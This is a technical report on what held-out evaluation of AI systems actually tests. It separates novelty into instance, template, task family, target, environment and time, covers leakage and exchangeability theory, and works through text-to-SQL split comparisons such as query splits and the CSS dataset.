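# Levels of Held-Out Evaluation for AI Systems: Instance, Template, Task Family, Target, Environment and Time

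## What an unseen test can differ in

A held-out test scores an AI system on cases that its developers kept out of everything they used to build or tune it. Machine learning has relied on such tests for decades, because a system that does well on its training examples may have memorised them. But people use "unseen" to mean different things. A test question may be unseen because its wording is new, because it concerns a database new to the system, or because someone wrote it last week. A system can handle one kind of novelty and fail at another, so a held-out score is hard to interpret without knowing what was new in the test.

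Developers usually divide their data into three parts. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the system's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Developers then use the validation data to compare versions, pick settings and decide when to stop. This makes the validation score unreliable as a final measure, since the best of thirty versions will owe part of its lead to luck on those particular cases. Developers should therefore use the test data only at the end. Large language models learn first from an enormous body of general text (pretraining) and then, often, from a smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning). This complicates the division, because the people who do the fine-tuning rarely control what went into the pretraining and may not even know what it was.

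The easiest way to get a test set is a random split, which sets aside instances drawn at random from one dataset. A group split adds the constraint that all instances sharing a stated attribute, such as the patient they came from, go on the same side of the split.

Either kind of split can leak. Leakage is information that the system gets in training but would not have in the use that the test is meant to represent. Contamination is leakage in which the training data contains test cases or close equivalents. One such equivalent is a semantic duplicate, a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item too.

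Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers from 17 scientific fields that together document leakage affecting 294 published papers. The cruder errors include multiplying rare cases before splitting the data, which put copies in both training and test sets, and predicting high blood pressure from a list that included blood-pressure drugs. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but different images of the same patients appeared in training and test. Kapoor and Narayanan count such overlap as leakage unless the claim itself concerns data with the same overlap. By that standard, a clinic that only wants to read further images of patients it already treats could legitimately use the same split. Whether a split leaks therefore depends on the claim, which has to state what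 is supposed to be new.

### One example at six levels

Text-to-SQL is a useful example because researchers in the field have argued for years about how to split data into training and test sets. A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary English and writes the query that answers it in SQL, the language programs use to query relational databases. These databases store facts in tables, and the layout of the tables and columns is called the schema. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) introduced Advising, a dataset built from questions that students ask about courses at the University of Michigan. Suppose a system was trained on the question "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" A test can differ from that question at six levels.

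| Level | What it is | A test case that is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One concrete test case, such as a single question with its answer | "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" |
| Template | The pattern that yields several instances through changes of name, number or wording | "Which of Professor Smith's courses meet on Fridays?", where training had questions about instructors and about days but never both together |
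| Task family | A set of templates that the same method or skill solves | "This query returns no rows. What is wrong with it?", where training had only look-ups |
| Target | The thing a case is about or acts on | "Who presents the show next season?", on a television database |
| Environment | The surroundings in which the system works | Another course question on the same database, but the system must now find the tables itself with a set of tools |
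| Time | The date at which the material came into being | A question that a student first typed after the training data ended |

Splits that assign each question-query pair individually to training or test mainly test for new instances. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that many queries in such a test set already occur in training with different names. To show this, they built a system that can only pick a stored query and fill in its blanks, and it was still competitive with earlier work on several datasets. Their alternative, the query split, divides the data by template. They replace the names and numbers in every query with variables, treat queries that become identical as one, and assign each resulting query, with all its questions, to training, validation or test.

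Templates can be defined at different levels of detail, so a description of a split has to include the level used. The templates in a query split keep the names of tables and columns. If those names are blanked out as well, "which rivers run through Florida" and "which cities are in Alabama" share a template, since both look up one column of one table where another column has a given value. In GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues count 246 distinct queries but only 98 of these coarser patterns. Many of the "new" queries in a query split of GeoQuery therefore probably share a coarser pattern with a training query. Keeping the names is reasonable within a single database but not across databases, because no two databases use quite the same table names and every query on a new one would automatically count as a new template.

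The standard example of a held-out target is *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas. No database appears in both the training and test sets. In other fields, the target is a protein, a patient, a code repository or, in a safety audit, the model being examined.

The environment matters more now that language models work as agents, taking many steps with tools instead of answering at once. *HarnessSQL* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text-to-SQL case as a question, a database, a harness and a hidden checker of the answer. The harness is the software between the model and the database. The one in the paper has four tools, which list the tables, show a schema, run a trial query and submit the final query. It also cuts off long results and stops slow queries, so two harnesses can give a model rather different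 views of the same database.

A test at the level of time, called a temporal holdout, uses only material created after a stated date, usually the end of the training data. Nobody can have copied its questions into the training set, but they may still resemble older ones, since students, for example, ask the same things every year.

### Six coordinates

The levels become easier to handle as coordinates. Write each case as

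c = (i, t, f, g, e, d)

for its instance, template, family, target, environment and date. A split is then a rule on which coordinates may recur in training. Choose the ones that have to be new. A case may enter the test set only if, on each chosen coordinate, no training case has the same value; for the date, the test case must fall after the cut-off and every training case on or before it. All the other coordinates are free to recur. A random split insists on a new i and leaves the rest to chance. A split by database insists on a new g as well. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a 2026 study of agents under that title, gives the corresponding rule for e: the set of training environments and the set of test environments have no member in common. It contrasts this with what it calls the most basic test, new tasks in an environment the agent already knows.

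Of the six levels, only instance, template and task family form an ordered sequence. A new family means new templates, and a new template means new instances. Target, environment and date can each be old or new, independently of that sequence and of each other. If the instance is always new, the sequence allows three possibilities (only the instance is new, the template is new too, or the family is new too), and each of the other three levels allows two. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different tests that could all be called "held-out".

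Real datasets fall in different places among the 24. WikiSQL, a collection of more than 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, keeps its test databases out of training, so the target is new. But Yu and colleagues object that its queries are all simple and limited to single tables, and Finegan-Dollak and colleagues count only 488 patterns in the whole collection, one of which accounts for more than half of it. The test therefore combines new databases with old templates. The main test in *HarnessSQL* appears to be the reverse, with new questions on familiar databases. Yang and colleagues generated its training questions over databases from the Spider 2.0-Lite collection, and the 135 test tasks come from the same collection.

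Difficulty does not always increase in the order of the list. *GLARE* (2026) describes a system that lets people query explanations of a model's behaviour in plain English. The system's fine-tuned language model made no errors when writing two kinds of SQL construct absent from its training, but it scored 45.1% on familiar queries in unfamiliar phrasing and got none right on those with a double negation. The new constructs are the larger departure by the table above, yet the model did better on them, apparently because it could assemble them from fragments it knew.

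The levels can vary independently, so a test that changes several at once, as Spider does with the database and the queries, cannot show which change caused a failure. The holdout gap isolates one level. It is the score when that level is shared with training minus the score when it is new, with everything else matched. Matching is hard when a new environment also changes the difficulty of the tasks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on text-to-SQL without the harness, and it then solved 14.1% of Spider 2.0-SQLite tasks without the tools and 9.6% with them. This 4.5-point difference understates the loss from the new environment, because the tools also make the tasks easier. Before any fine-tuning, they raised the same model's score from 2.2% to 15.5%. A better comparison keeps the test fixed and varies the training. With the tools available at test time, the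 model scored 30.4% after fine-tuning inside the harness and 9.6% after fine-tuning outside it. Familiarity with the environment does not account for all of that 20.8-point difference, since training inside the harness also showed the model worked examples of exploring a database and recovering from errors.

The same experiment contains a clear case of shallow generalization, in which a gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Fine-tuning without the harness raised the score without tools from 2.2% to 14.1% on Spider 2.0-SQLite. On the two other text-to-SQL benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, the score rose only from 1.0% to 1.3% and from 3.3% to 3.7%.

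### Drawing the boundaries

The table's short definitions leave some cases unclear. A workable rule for deciding whether something belongs to the target or the environment is to swap it while keeping the request fixed. If the correct answer changes, what was swapped is part of the target. If the correct answer stays the same and only the route to it or the form in which the system sees it changes, what was swapped is part of the environment.

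A patient is a target by this rule, because another patient may have another diagnosis. A hospital is an environment, because moving a patient to a different scanner changes the image but not the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan separate the two cases similarly. They classify patients who appear on both sides of a split under dependence between training and test samples. They classify pneumonia models that learned from one hospital's images and did not generalize to another's under bias in the choice of test data. A new hospital also brings new patients, so testing there normally changes both the target and the environment. If the task is to forecast how many beds a hospital will need, the hospital becomes the target.

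For a coding agent, the repository is the target, since the right repair depends on the code in it. The agent's container, search tool, command line and time limit are part of the environment. Sometimes one thing is partly target and partly environment. If the container holds an old version of a library and the right repair depends on that version, the version is part of the target. Similarly, when an agent books flights, the fares on an airline's site are part of the target because they change the right answer, while the site's menus are part of the environment because they don't.

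Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested agents on tools that had changed since training. In one test they gave the tools random names, which is purely a change of environment because the correct answer stays the same. In another they kept the tool's interface but changed its calculation, so that it multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They class both as shifts in the agent's set of actions. Under the swap rule, however, the second is a change in what the question is about, because the redefined tool has a different correct result.

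Between template and family, the thing to compare is the method. Write down the steps that solve the training cases. If those steps also solve the test case once new names, columns or conditions are in place, the two share a family, whatever the query looks like. Friday courses taught by Professor Smith need the same filtering as Friday courses in general, with one more condition. Working out why a query returns nothing needs something else. This is the softest of the boundaries. Two competent people could draw it differently, and whoever claims that a family is new ought to publish the list of families. (The protein families of biology are a different matter. They are groups of related targets, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn against scattering their members across a split for just that reason.)

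At all six levels, whether a test is new also depends on which agent or system it is supposed to be new to. *MemCo* (2026) describes agents that share a memory while they do household tasks in a text simulation. It calls an environment unseen if the agent under evaluation gathered no experience there, even if other agents did and their experience is available through the shared memory. This definition is legitimate for studying collaboration, but the environment is not new to the system as a whole, which includes the memory. The same benchmark also has an official split by room layout, which *MemCo* treats as a separate axis, so a kitchen can be unfamiliar to the agent in either sense or both.

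### Other ways to divide the field

The six-way list is one useful division among several, and no body has made it a standard. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the work on agents and found no universally accepted framework for generalizability. Their own definition covers variation in instructions, tasks, environments and domains. They also show that, without a shared framework, groups use "generalizable" differently. One group applies it to an agent that handles objects in various indoor rooms, another to an agent that also does so outdoors, and a third to an agent that works on several kinds of website. Lv and colleagues divide by queries, tools, observations and domains. This splits the environment more finely than the list here, because a renamed tool and a result in an unfamiliar format count as separate shifts. *An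 Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) uses only schema, query and language.

The most systematic alternative comes from research on language. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments and sorted them along five axes. One axis is the study's motive, which may be practical, cognitive (does the model generalize as people do?), intrinsic (has it learned the task as intended?) or related to fairness. The other four axes describe the test itself.

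The type of generalization is the axis closest to the six levels, and Hupkes and colleagues list six types. Compositional generalization means recombining known elements, as in the question about Professor Smith's Friday courses. It corresponds roughly to a new template, and their examples include the paper by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues. Generalization across tasks corresponds to a new task family. Generalization across domains covers new subject matter, styles and groups of writers, and Hupkes and colleagues also include new time periods here. The other three types are structural (new grammatical forms), cross-lingual, and robustness, by which they mean that a model does not rely on accidental regularities in its training data.

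A second axis, the type of data shift, puts the matter in terms of probability. Let x be the input and y the correct output. Their joint distribution factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and either factor can differ between training and test. In a covariate shift the inputs change while the right output for a given input stays the same. In a label shift the inputs stay and the right output changes: "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. A full shift changes both. Which of these a new database amounts to depends on what one counts as the input. If x is only the question, the same words may call for a different query on the new database, and that is a change in p(y | x). If x includes the schema, the question has one right query again and only the inputs have changed. Yu and colleagues built Spider in this second way, and they note that most earlier systems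 did without the schema because they never left their one database.

Tests also differ in the source of the shift between training and test data. The shift may occur naturally between two bodies of text, or an experimenter may produce it by dividing one natural body of text, generating one of the two sides, or generating everything. The six coordinates don't record this source, although it matters. A template counts as new whether a script or a student produced it, but Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that the average query in each human-written dataset they examined joins more than one table, while WikiSQL's automatically generated queries never do. Hupkes and colleagues report that over 20% of the studies with a practical motive used artificially divided or fully generated data, and they doubt how much can be learned about practice from such tests.

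Most of what the language taxonomy lacks came in with agents. A new tool interface doesn't fit naturally into any of its types. Its "domain" type has to cover a new database, a new hospital and a new year, although models fail on these for different reasons and testing them requires different splits. The six coordinates, however, handle language badly. They would count a German question about MATH 456 as one more instance, which understates the change. They also have no place for the taxonomy's robustness type, which concerns why a model fails more than what was new about the test.

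The two schemes can be used together. Hupkes and colleagues define a split as a rule that admits or rejects each data point according to some property of interest, τ, and each of the six coordinates is one possible choice of τ. The six levels therefore describe their axis of types in more detail, and the other axes can be recorded alongside the levels. Hupkes and colleagues provide an evaluation card for this, a small grid on which researchers mark where each of their experiments falls.

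The most useful axis to borrow is the locus, the pair of stages between which the shift occurs. The test data may differ from the fine-tuning data, from the pretraining data or from both, or the shift may lie between pretraining and fine-tuning. A query pattern missing from 2,000 fine-tuning examples may well occur in the pretraining text, such as in a forum post about SQL. The template is then new relative to the fine-tuning data but not to the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalization without checking how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such studies grew over the five years Hupkes and colleagues tracked, and most of them test a pretrained model directly. The researchers suspect that the cause is the size of the pretraining datasets, many of which are not public. An outside tester without access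 to such a dataset can fill in all six coordinates for every test case but not for the training data.

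## What theory lets a held-out score show

People usually quote a held-out score, which is an average over tested cases, as a claim about untested cases. Probability theory supports this inference only if the testers chose their cases in certain ways.

### Independent draws from one distribution

Suppose that every case, whether it serves for training, testing or later use, is an independent draw from one distribution P. Developers train a system on some of the cases, fix it, and score it on n others, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let a be the system's accuracy over the whole of P. Each test case scores 1 with probability a, so the average test score has expected value a and a standard error of

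√(a(1 − a)/n).

With a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points. A random split satisfies the conditions, because a random part of a set of independent draws is also a set of independent draws.

The argument assumes nothing about how the system works, so it applies equally to a two-line formula and to a language model that has memorised much of its training data. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, call this a crucial property of held-out testing that people often overlook. The argument weakens if developers use the test scores to choose between versions of the system.

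The conclusion applies only to further draws from P. If students keep asking the same popular question, some test questions will match training questions word for word. The score is still a correct estimate for next semester's students if they repeat questions at the same rate, but it may not hold for students at another university.

Benchmarks often fail the independence condition. Ten questions made by filling in one template resemble each other far more than ten questions drawn separately would.

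### Exchangeability and the unit of sampling

Many guarantees need only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability of the whole dataset. If a new case is exchangeable with the held-out cases, it is no more likely to be unusual than any of them, since it could equally well have been one of them.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use schoolchildren to show how groups break this condition. A researcher picks classrooms in a city and tests several children in each, so classmates' results are likely to be correlated. Swapping two classmates doesn't change the probability of the data, and neither does swapping two whole classrooms. But swapping two children from different classrooms disturbs the resemblance within each class, so the pooled list of children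 is not exchangeable. Whole groups are still exchangeable with each other, and so are the members within each group, a condition Lee and colleagues call hierarchical exchangeability. A benchmark made from templates has the same structure, with templates as classrooms and questions as children.

Under this condition, a claim about children in new classrooms needs a test that sets aside whole classrooms. Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee for such a design. Their method produces prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. It fits a model on some groups, measures how far the model's predictions miss on K₁ other groups, and sets the width of the interval from those misses. Each group gets the same total weight, however many members it has. For a case from a new group, the interval then contains the true outcome with probability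 at least 1 − α and, if no two groups produce tied misses, at most

1 − α + 2/(K₁ + 1).

The bound depends on the number of groups, not the number of cases. The method reserves a weight of 1/(K₁ + 1) for an infinitely large miss, so a 95% interval is infinitely wide unless K₁ is at least 19. Eighteen classrooms with a thousand children each would not be enough. Similarly, a benchmark with thousands of questions in six task families provides a sample of only six when the claim is about a seventh family. Those six count as a sample only if someone drew them from a wider population of families, and most benchmark authors choose their families by hand.

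Lee and colleagues call predicting for a new child in a classroom already in the study "a fundamentally different inference problem". *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) likewise treats predicting a new observation on a new subject and predicting one on an existing subject as separate tasks. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses the intermediate case, where a few observations from the test group are already available. A language model given a few worked examples from an unfamiliar task family in its prompt is in roughly this position.

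A random split can be valid even when the data are grouped. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, gave a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, suits correlated data. The future case must be related to its training set in the same way as the held-out case was to its own, meaning that the two pairs have the same joint distribution. The 2019 analysis assumed squared error, but Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the criterion is sufficient for any measure of error.

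One of their examples is a study that measures the same entities on several days, where each outcome depends partly on the entity and partly on the day. Under a random split, a test measurement usually shares both its entity and its day with some of the training data. On a new day, a measurement of a known entity shares only the entity, and a measurement of an unseen entity shares neither. The random split is therefore too optimistic for both uses, and normally more so for unseen entities.

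Yuval and Rosset also derive the size of the bias for a wide class of error measures. For squared error it comes to

2 × [Cov(prediction, outcome) under the random split − Cov(prediction, outcome) in future use],

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. An invented example shows how it works. A crude system predicts a child's mark by copying the mark of a classmate in the training data, or that of a random child if there is no classmate. Marks have a variance of 100 between classes and 100 within them. Copying a classmate gives a mean squared error of 200, and copying a stranger gives 400. The difference of 200 is twice the covariance between classmates, which is 100. A random split would report an error near 200 for a system that will have an error of 400 in every new classroom.

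Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies similar reasoning to AI benchmarks. Success on a set of legal questions fits both "general legal reasoning" and the narrower "answering legal questions when the text is supplied". These descriptions differ on requests that require research, but the test contains none, and more questions written under the same narrow rule may never show which description is right. Reynolds recommends holding out whole templates or item families even for the modest claim that a score extends to further questions under the benchmark's own rules.

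His worked example is a law firm testing an AI assistant that drafts research memos. The firm keeps all requests from one client file on the same side of the split, and its final test takes only one request per file. In the constructed results, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses still has defects after a lawyer's review, compared with 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. Both kinds of request belong to employment law, but the test covers only these two, and their defect rates differ. The 400 files therefore give little support to a claim about employment law in general.

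### The chance of a relative in training

How often a random split puts related items on both sides is easy to calculate. Take a group of m items, such as the questions made from one template, and a split that sends each item to training with probability p, independently of the others. A test item from this group has m − 1 relatives. Each relative stays out of training with probability 1 − p, so they all stay out with probability (1 − p)^(m − 1). The chance that at least one relative is in training is therefore

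1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1).

If each template has 10 items and a random 80% of all items go into training, the chance that a test item has no relative (another item from the same template) in training is 0.2^9, or about 5 in 10 million. A benchmark with 1,000 such templates has about 2,000 test items, and the expected number without a relative in training is about 0.001. Even if each template has only two items, 80% of the test items have their partner in training.

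| Items per group | 50% of data in training | 80% in training | 90% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.99995% | over 99.99999% |

Most real splits fix the size of the training set in advance. This makes a test item slightly more likely to have a relative in training, because the item itself already fills one of the test places. Shrinking the training set helps very little. With 10 items per template, the training share would have to fall to about 7% before half the test items had no relative in training. When groups differ in size, the large ones largely determine the overall rate because they supply most of the test items. If half the templates have one item and half have ten, ten elevenths of the items belong to the large templates, and about 91% of test items have a relative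 in training when 80% of items go to training.

Removing exact copies does not solve this problem. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who teaches CHEM 789 next semester?" are different strings, so a program that deletes duplicates keeps both. If a template has ten distinct questions and three copies, deletion lowers m from 13 to 10, and the chance of a relative remains practically 100%. A group split does work, as does keeping a single item from each group, which the law firm did in its final test. With m = 1 the formula gives zero, and Lee and colleagues note that hierarchical exchangeability then reduces to the ordinary kind. But keeping one item per group discards most of the data.

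The same formula applies to task families, where m is larger. In a family of 20 templates with 10 items each, every test item has 199 relatives. A random split of a benchmark with families this large will practically never produce a test item from a new family, so the score cannot show how the system would do on one. The formula covers only relatives within the benchmark, and the pretraining data may contain more. It also gives only the chance that a relative is present. How much that relative raises the score depends on what the system learns from it, which has to be measured by experiment.

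### Measuring the holdout gap

The holdout gap can now have a formal definition. Let C be a set of test cases, and let s(D, c) be the score on case c of a system trained on dataset D. For a given level, such as the template, build two training sets. In D₁, every test case's template also occurs in training. In D₀, none does. The holdout gap at that level is

G = average over c in C of [s(D₁, c) − s(D₀, c)].

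G measures the named level only if the two training sets are the same size and are related to the test cases in the same way at every other level. Both systems must also be tested on the same cases, or at least equally difficult ones. If developers create D₀ by deleting relatives from D₁, they must replace them with the same number of unrelated items, because otherwise part of the gap comes from having less data.

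The bias Yuval and Rosset derive is a holdout gap expressed as error. They assume the same input distribution and training size on both sides of the gap, so the two sides differ only in their relation to the training data.

As with the text-to-SQL tools, a difference in difficulty can distort the gap. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, includes an example in which a system learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is then tested on photographs of North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to find. If the North American fields are denser, the system would do worse on them even if it had trained on North American photographs. The gap between its scores on new European photographs and on North American ones would then overstate the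 loss due to unfamiliarity.

The ideal comparison trains a second system entirely on data like the test data, but this was not feasible for any dataset in *WILDS* because most of the data was in the training part. *WILDS* instead replaces some of the training images with images from the test regions, keeps the total about the same, and tests both systems only on the test regions. For wheat, accuracy was 63.3% with the mixed training set and 49.6% with the original one. This gap of 13.7 points may be an underestimate, since the system trained on the mixed set had to fit both kinds of field at once. Testing separately on the training and test sides is easier to defend when there are many groups and they are assigned to sides at random, as with the camera traps and code repositories in *WILDS*.

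The largest gap listed in *WILDS*, 36.2 points on a dataset of online comments, is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst subgroup. It may be a serious failure, but because the subgroups occur in training, it is not a holdout gap by the definition above.

A new family always brings new templates, so the baseline for a family gap should be a test on new templates from known families. Suppose a system scores 90% on new instances of known templates, 75% on new templates in known families and 50% on new families, with everything else matched. The template gap is 15 points and the family gap is 25. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would attribute all 40 points to the new family.

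All of this requires two training runs. Researchers can fine-tune a model twice, but an outsider cannot repeat the pretraining of a commercial model with one task family removed. The outsider can only compare the model's scores on different test cases and argue that the cases are equally difficult.

### What finitely many tests can certify

Wu and colleagues ask more generally when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole range of tasks. They call that range a task family, but it contains every task the claim covers, so it can be much broader than the task-family level in this report.

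They assume that the model is fixed and that the evaluator cannot look inside it, only submit items and see a judge's verdict on each answer. The evaluator may choose each item based on earlier verdicts, and may use items from outside the tasks being tested. It also knows the full range of tasks when designing the test, which is a generous assumption because in practice nobody has a complete list of what users will ask. Lee and colleagues don't need such a list, but they need the groups to be exchangeable. A benchmark of hand-picked families, meant to represent tasks in general, meets neither requirement.

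In the first of their two settings, the evaluator must estimate the model's average error in each of m environments. An environment is any distribution of questions and answers, so it could represent a hospital, a template or a year. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, all m estimates must be within ε of the true values.

Without some relation between the environments, estimating a model's error in every one takes about as many tests as evaluating each separately. Wu and colleagues prove this with a construction in which each environment is a single question, and the model's chance of failing it is slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the other questions. Results on one question therefore give no information about another. The number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², where m is the number of environments and ε is the allowed estimation error, even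 if only the error in the worst environment is needed.

Testing can be much cheaper when the environments overlap, meaning that the same items can turn up in several of them. The evaluator draws items from one common distribution q and uses every verdict for all the environments, with weights. If an item is twice as likely in environment i as in q, its verdict counts double for i. This works well if no environment differs too much from q. The measure of difference is the χ²-divergence, the average under q of (pᵢ/q − 1)², where pᵢ is the distribution of environment i. Let V be the largest such divergence among the environments when q is the best possible choice. Then a number of tests of the order of

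(1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε²

is enough. Take 1,000 environments, with ε and δ both at 0.05. Ignoring constant factors, unrelated environments need about 400,000 tests, while environments that each cover a different half of one common pool of items (V is at most 1) need about 8,000.

The bound is close to the best possible. The factor log m is unavoidable in general, even when V is at most 1. Wu and colleagues also show that any valid bound must grow with V, provided that no environment puts far more weight than q does on very rare items. They leave open whether that condition is necessary. The method extends to infinitely many environments if each is close to a member of some finite set of them.

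These results offer little help with new task families. Tests on a common pool of cases can cover hospitals that see the same diseases in different proportions, because their cases overlap, but two task families usually have no items in common. When m environments share no items, V equals m − 1, and the bound is no better than testing each one separately. Success on look-up questions, however many there are, cannot show that a model can debug a query without an assumption about how the two skills are connected in the model.

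The second setting concerns exact claims, such as that a model always adds correctly or makes at most a certain number of errors. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for models that are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The inputs are strings of n bits, and the evaluator wants to count the inputs on which the circuit fails. For sufficiently large n, and circuits above a modest size, no evaluator can reliably get this count right to within M using T tests if

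T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2).

The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Under the stated condition, the tests miss the whole run with probability at least 3/4. When they do, the evaluator sees only correct answers and cannot tell which circuit it has.

Adding two 20-bit numbers, for example, takes 40 bits of input, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. A million random tests would probably miss a block of about 275,000 failures. If the model passed them all, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that its average failure rate is below about 3 in a million, but not that it always adds correctly.

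Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including language models, but have not proved them. They also give an exception, parity functions. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, the chance that 20 random tests fail to expose a wrong one is about one in a million. This works because the known structure ties the model's answers on untested inputs to its answers on tested ones.

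## Splitting the same dataset in different ways

The easiest way to estimate a holdout gap is to keep one dataset and change only the rule that divides it. Researchers train and test a system under a random split, repeat this under a group split, and compare the scores. The two test sets contain different cases from the same pool, so with enough groups they should be about equally hard.

### From questions to queries

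In 2018, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used eight text-to-SQL datasets to compare their query split with the usual split by question-query pair, which they call a question split.

Their baseline can only pick a stored query and fill in its blanks, so it necessarily scores 0% on every query split. Its 80% on the question split of Advising is more informative. None of the five neural systems in the same comparison scored above 70%.

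The best of those five on Advising was a copying model, a neural network that writes a query piece by piece and can copy names from the question. The table gives the accuracy of both systems on five of the datasets. The "ceiling" is the score the baseline would get if it always picked the right stored template and filled it correctly. It is roughly the share of test questions in the question split whose template also occurs in training.

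| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline: question split / query split | Copying model: question split / query split | Ceiling on the question split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 100 |
| ATIS (flight bookings) | 5.6 | 46 / 0 | 51 / 32 | 69 |
| Scholar (academic publications) | 4.2 | 52 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 84 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 / 0 | 71 / 20 | 78 |
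| Academic (another publications database) | 1.1 | 0 / 0 | 81 / 74 | 11 |

The copying model can write new queries, but on Advising it hardly ever did. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues sorted its outputs on the query split and found that 675 of 705 were the wrong query from elsewhere in the dataset with different names in it, so the model behaved much like the baseline. On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs were of this kind, while 111 were correct and 162 matched no known query, either because of small slips such as an extra comma or because the model had recombined pieces of queries it knew. One likely reason for the difference is that Advising has only 211 distinct queries, each with about 22 questions, and a model can do well on such data by learning to recognise which query a question calls for.

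Subtracting the query-split score from the question-split score understates the template gap when the question split already tests some new templates. On ATIS, about 31% of the test questions in the question split need a template absent from training. Suppose the copying model gets 32% of those right, as it did on the query split. To reach 51% overall, it must get about 60% right on the questions with known templates. The gap between known and new templates is therefore about 28 points, compared with 19 points between the published scores.

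The difference on Academic is small for another reason. The dataset has only 1.1 questions per query, so the question split and the query split are almost the same, and the 7-point difference reveals little about the model. Its 74% accuracy on new queries is better evidence that it could generalize on this dataset, though Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that the simplicity of the data helped. Every question begins with "return me", names a field and perhaps adds some conditions. Two other small datasets, about films and local businesses, also have few questions per query, but the copying model got only 9% and 4% right on their query splits. Repetition in the data inflates the question-split score, but when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per query in four of the larger datasets, accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell.

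### Templates and databases in CSS

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *CSS*, a Chinese text-to-SQL dataset about medical records, from templates. It allows a cleaner comparison because they know which template each example came from. They started with the layouts of two real databases, one for health insurance and one for hospital treatment, and filled them with invented records to protect patients' privacy. They then wrote 434 templates, each a question and its query with blanks for names, dates and other values. Filling in each template ten times gave 4,340 examples. Paid annotators then rewrote the questions, with instructions to make the ten from each template differ from each other as much as possible.

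To test systems on new databases, Zhang and colleagues made 19 more from the original two. They inserted a linking table between two tables, merged two tables into one, or split a table by the values of a column such as gender. The new databases added 29,280 examples.

The table shows test results for two text-to-SQL systems, RATSQL and LGESQL. Both use a pretrained language model to read the question together with the database schema. The measure, exact match without values, counts a query as correct if it is equivalent to the reference query apart from the particular names and numbers in it.

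| Unit of the split | Examples | Share in training | RATSQL | LGESQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 4,340 | 80% of examples | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Template | 4,340 | 80% of templates | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| Database | 33,620 | 60% of databases | 43.4% | not reported |

The 30.1-point difference between RATSQL's first two scores is a good estimate of a template gap because both experiments use the same examples, databases and share of data in training, and the mixture that complicates ATIS is absent. With ten examples per template and 80% of examples in training, the formula for the chance of a relative implies that practically every test question in the random split has a relative in training. If the query must also contain the right values, RATSQL scores 79.1% and 53.0%, a gap of 26.1 points.

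The main source of uncertainty is the small number of templates in the test, about 43 (ten per cent of 434). If a system gets either all ten examples of a template right or all ten wrong, the standard error of the 58.9% is about 7.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for 434 independent questions. A gap of 30 points is too large to be explained by which templates ended up in the test, and RATSQL's score on the 43 or so validation templates was similar, at 60.5%. LGESQL leads RATSQL by 1.8 points on the random split and trails it by 0.4 on the template split, but neither difference is large enough to show which system is better.

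Zhang and colleagues also tested PICARD, whose score fell from 70.3% to 49.8%, but its figures are harder to trust. Under the random split, it scored 93.8% on the validation data and 70.3% on the test data, although both are random samples of about 434 examples from the same pool. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than a few points, so one of these two scores may be a mistake.

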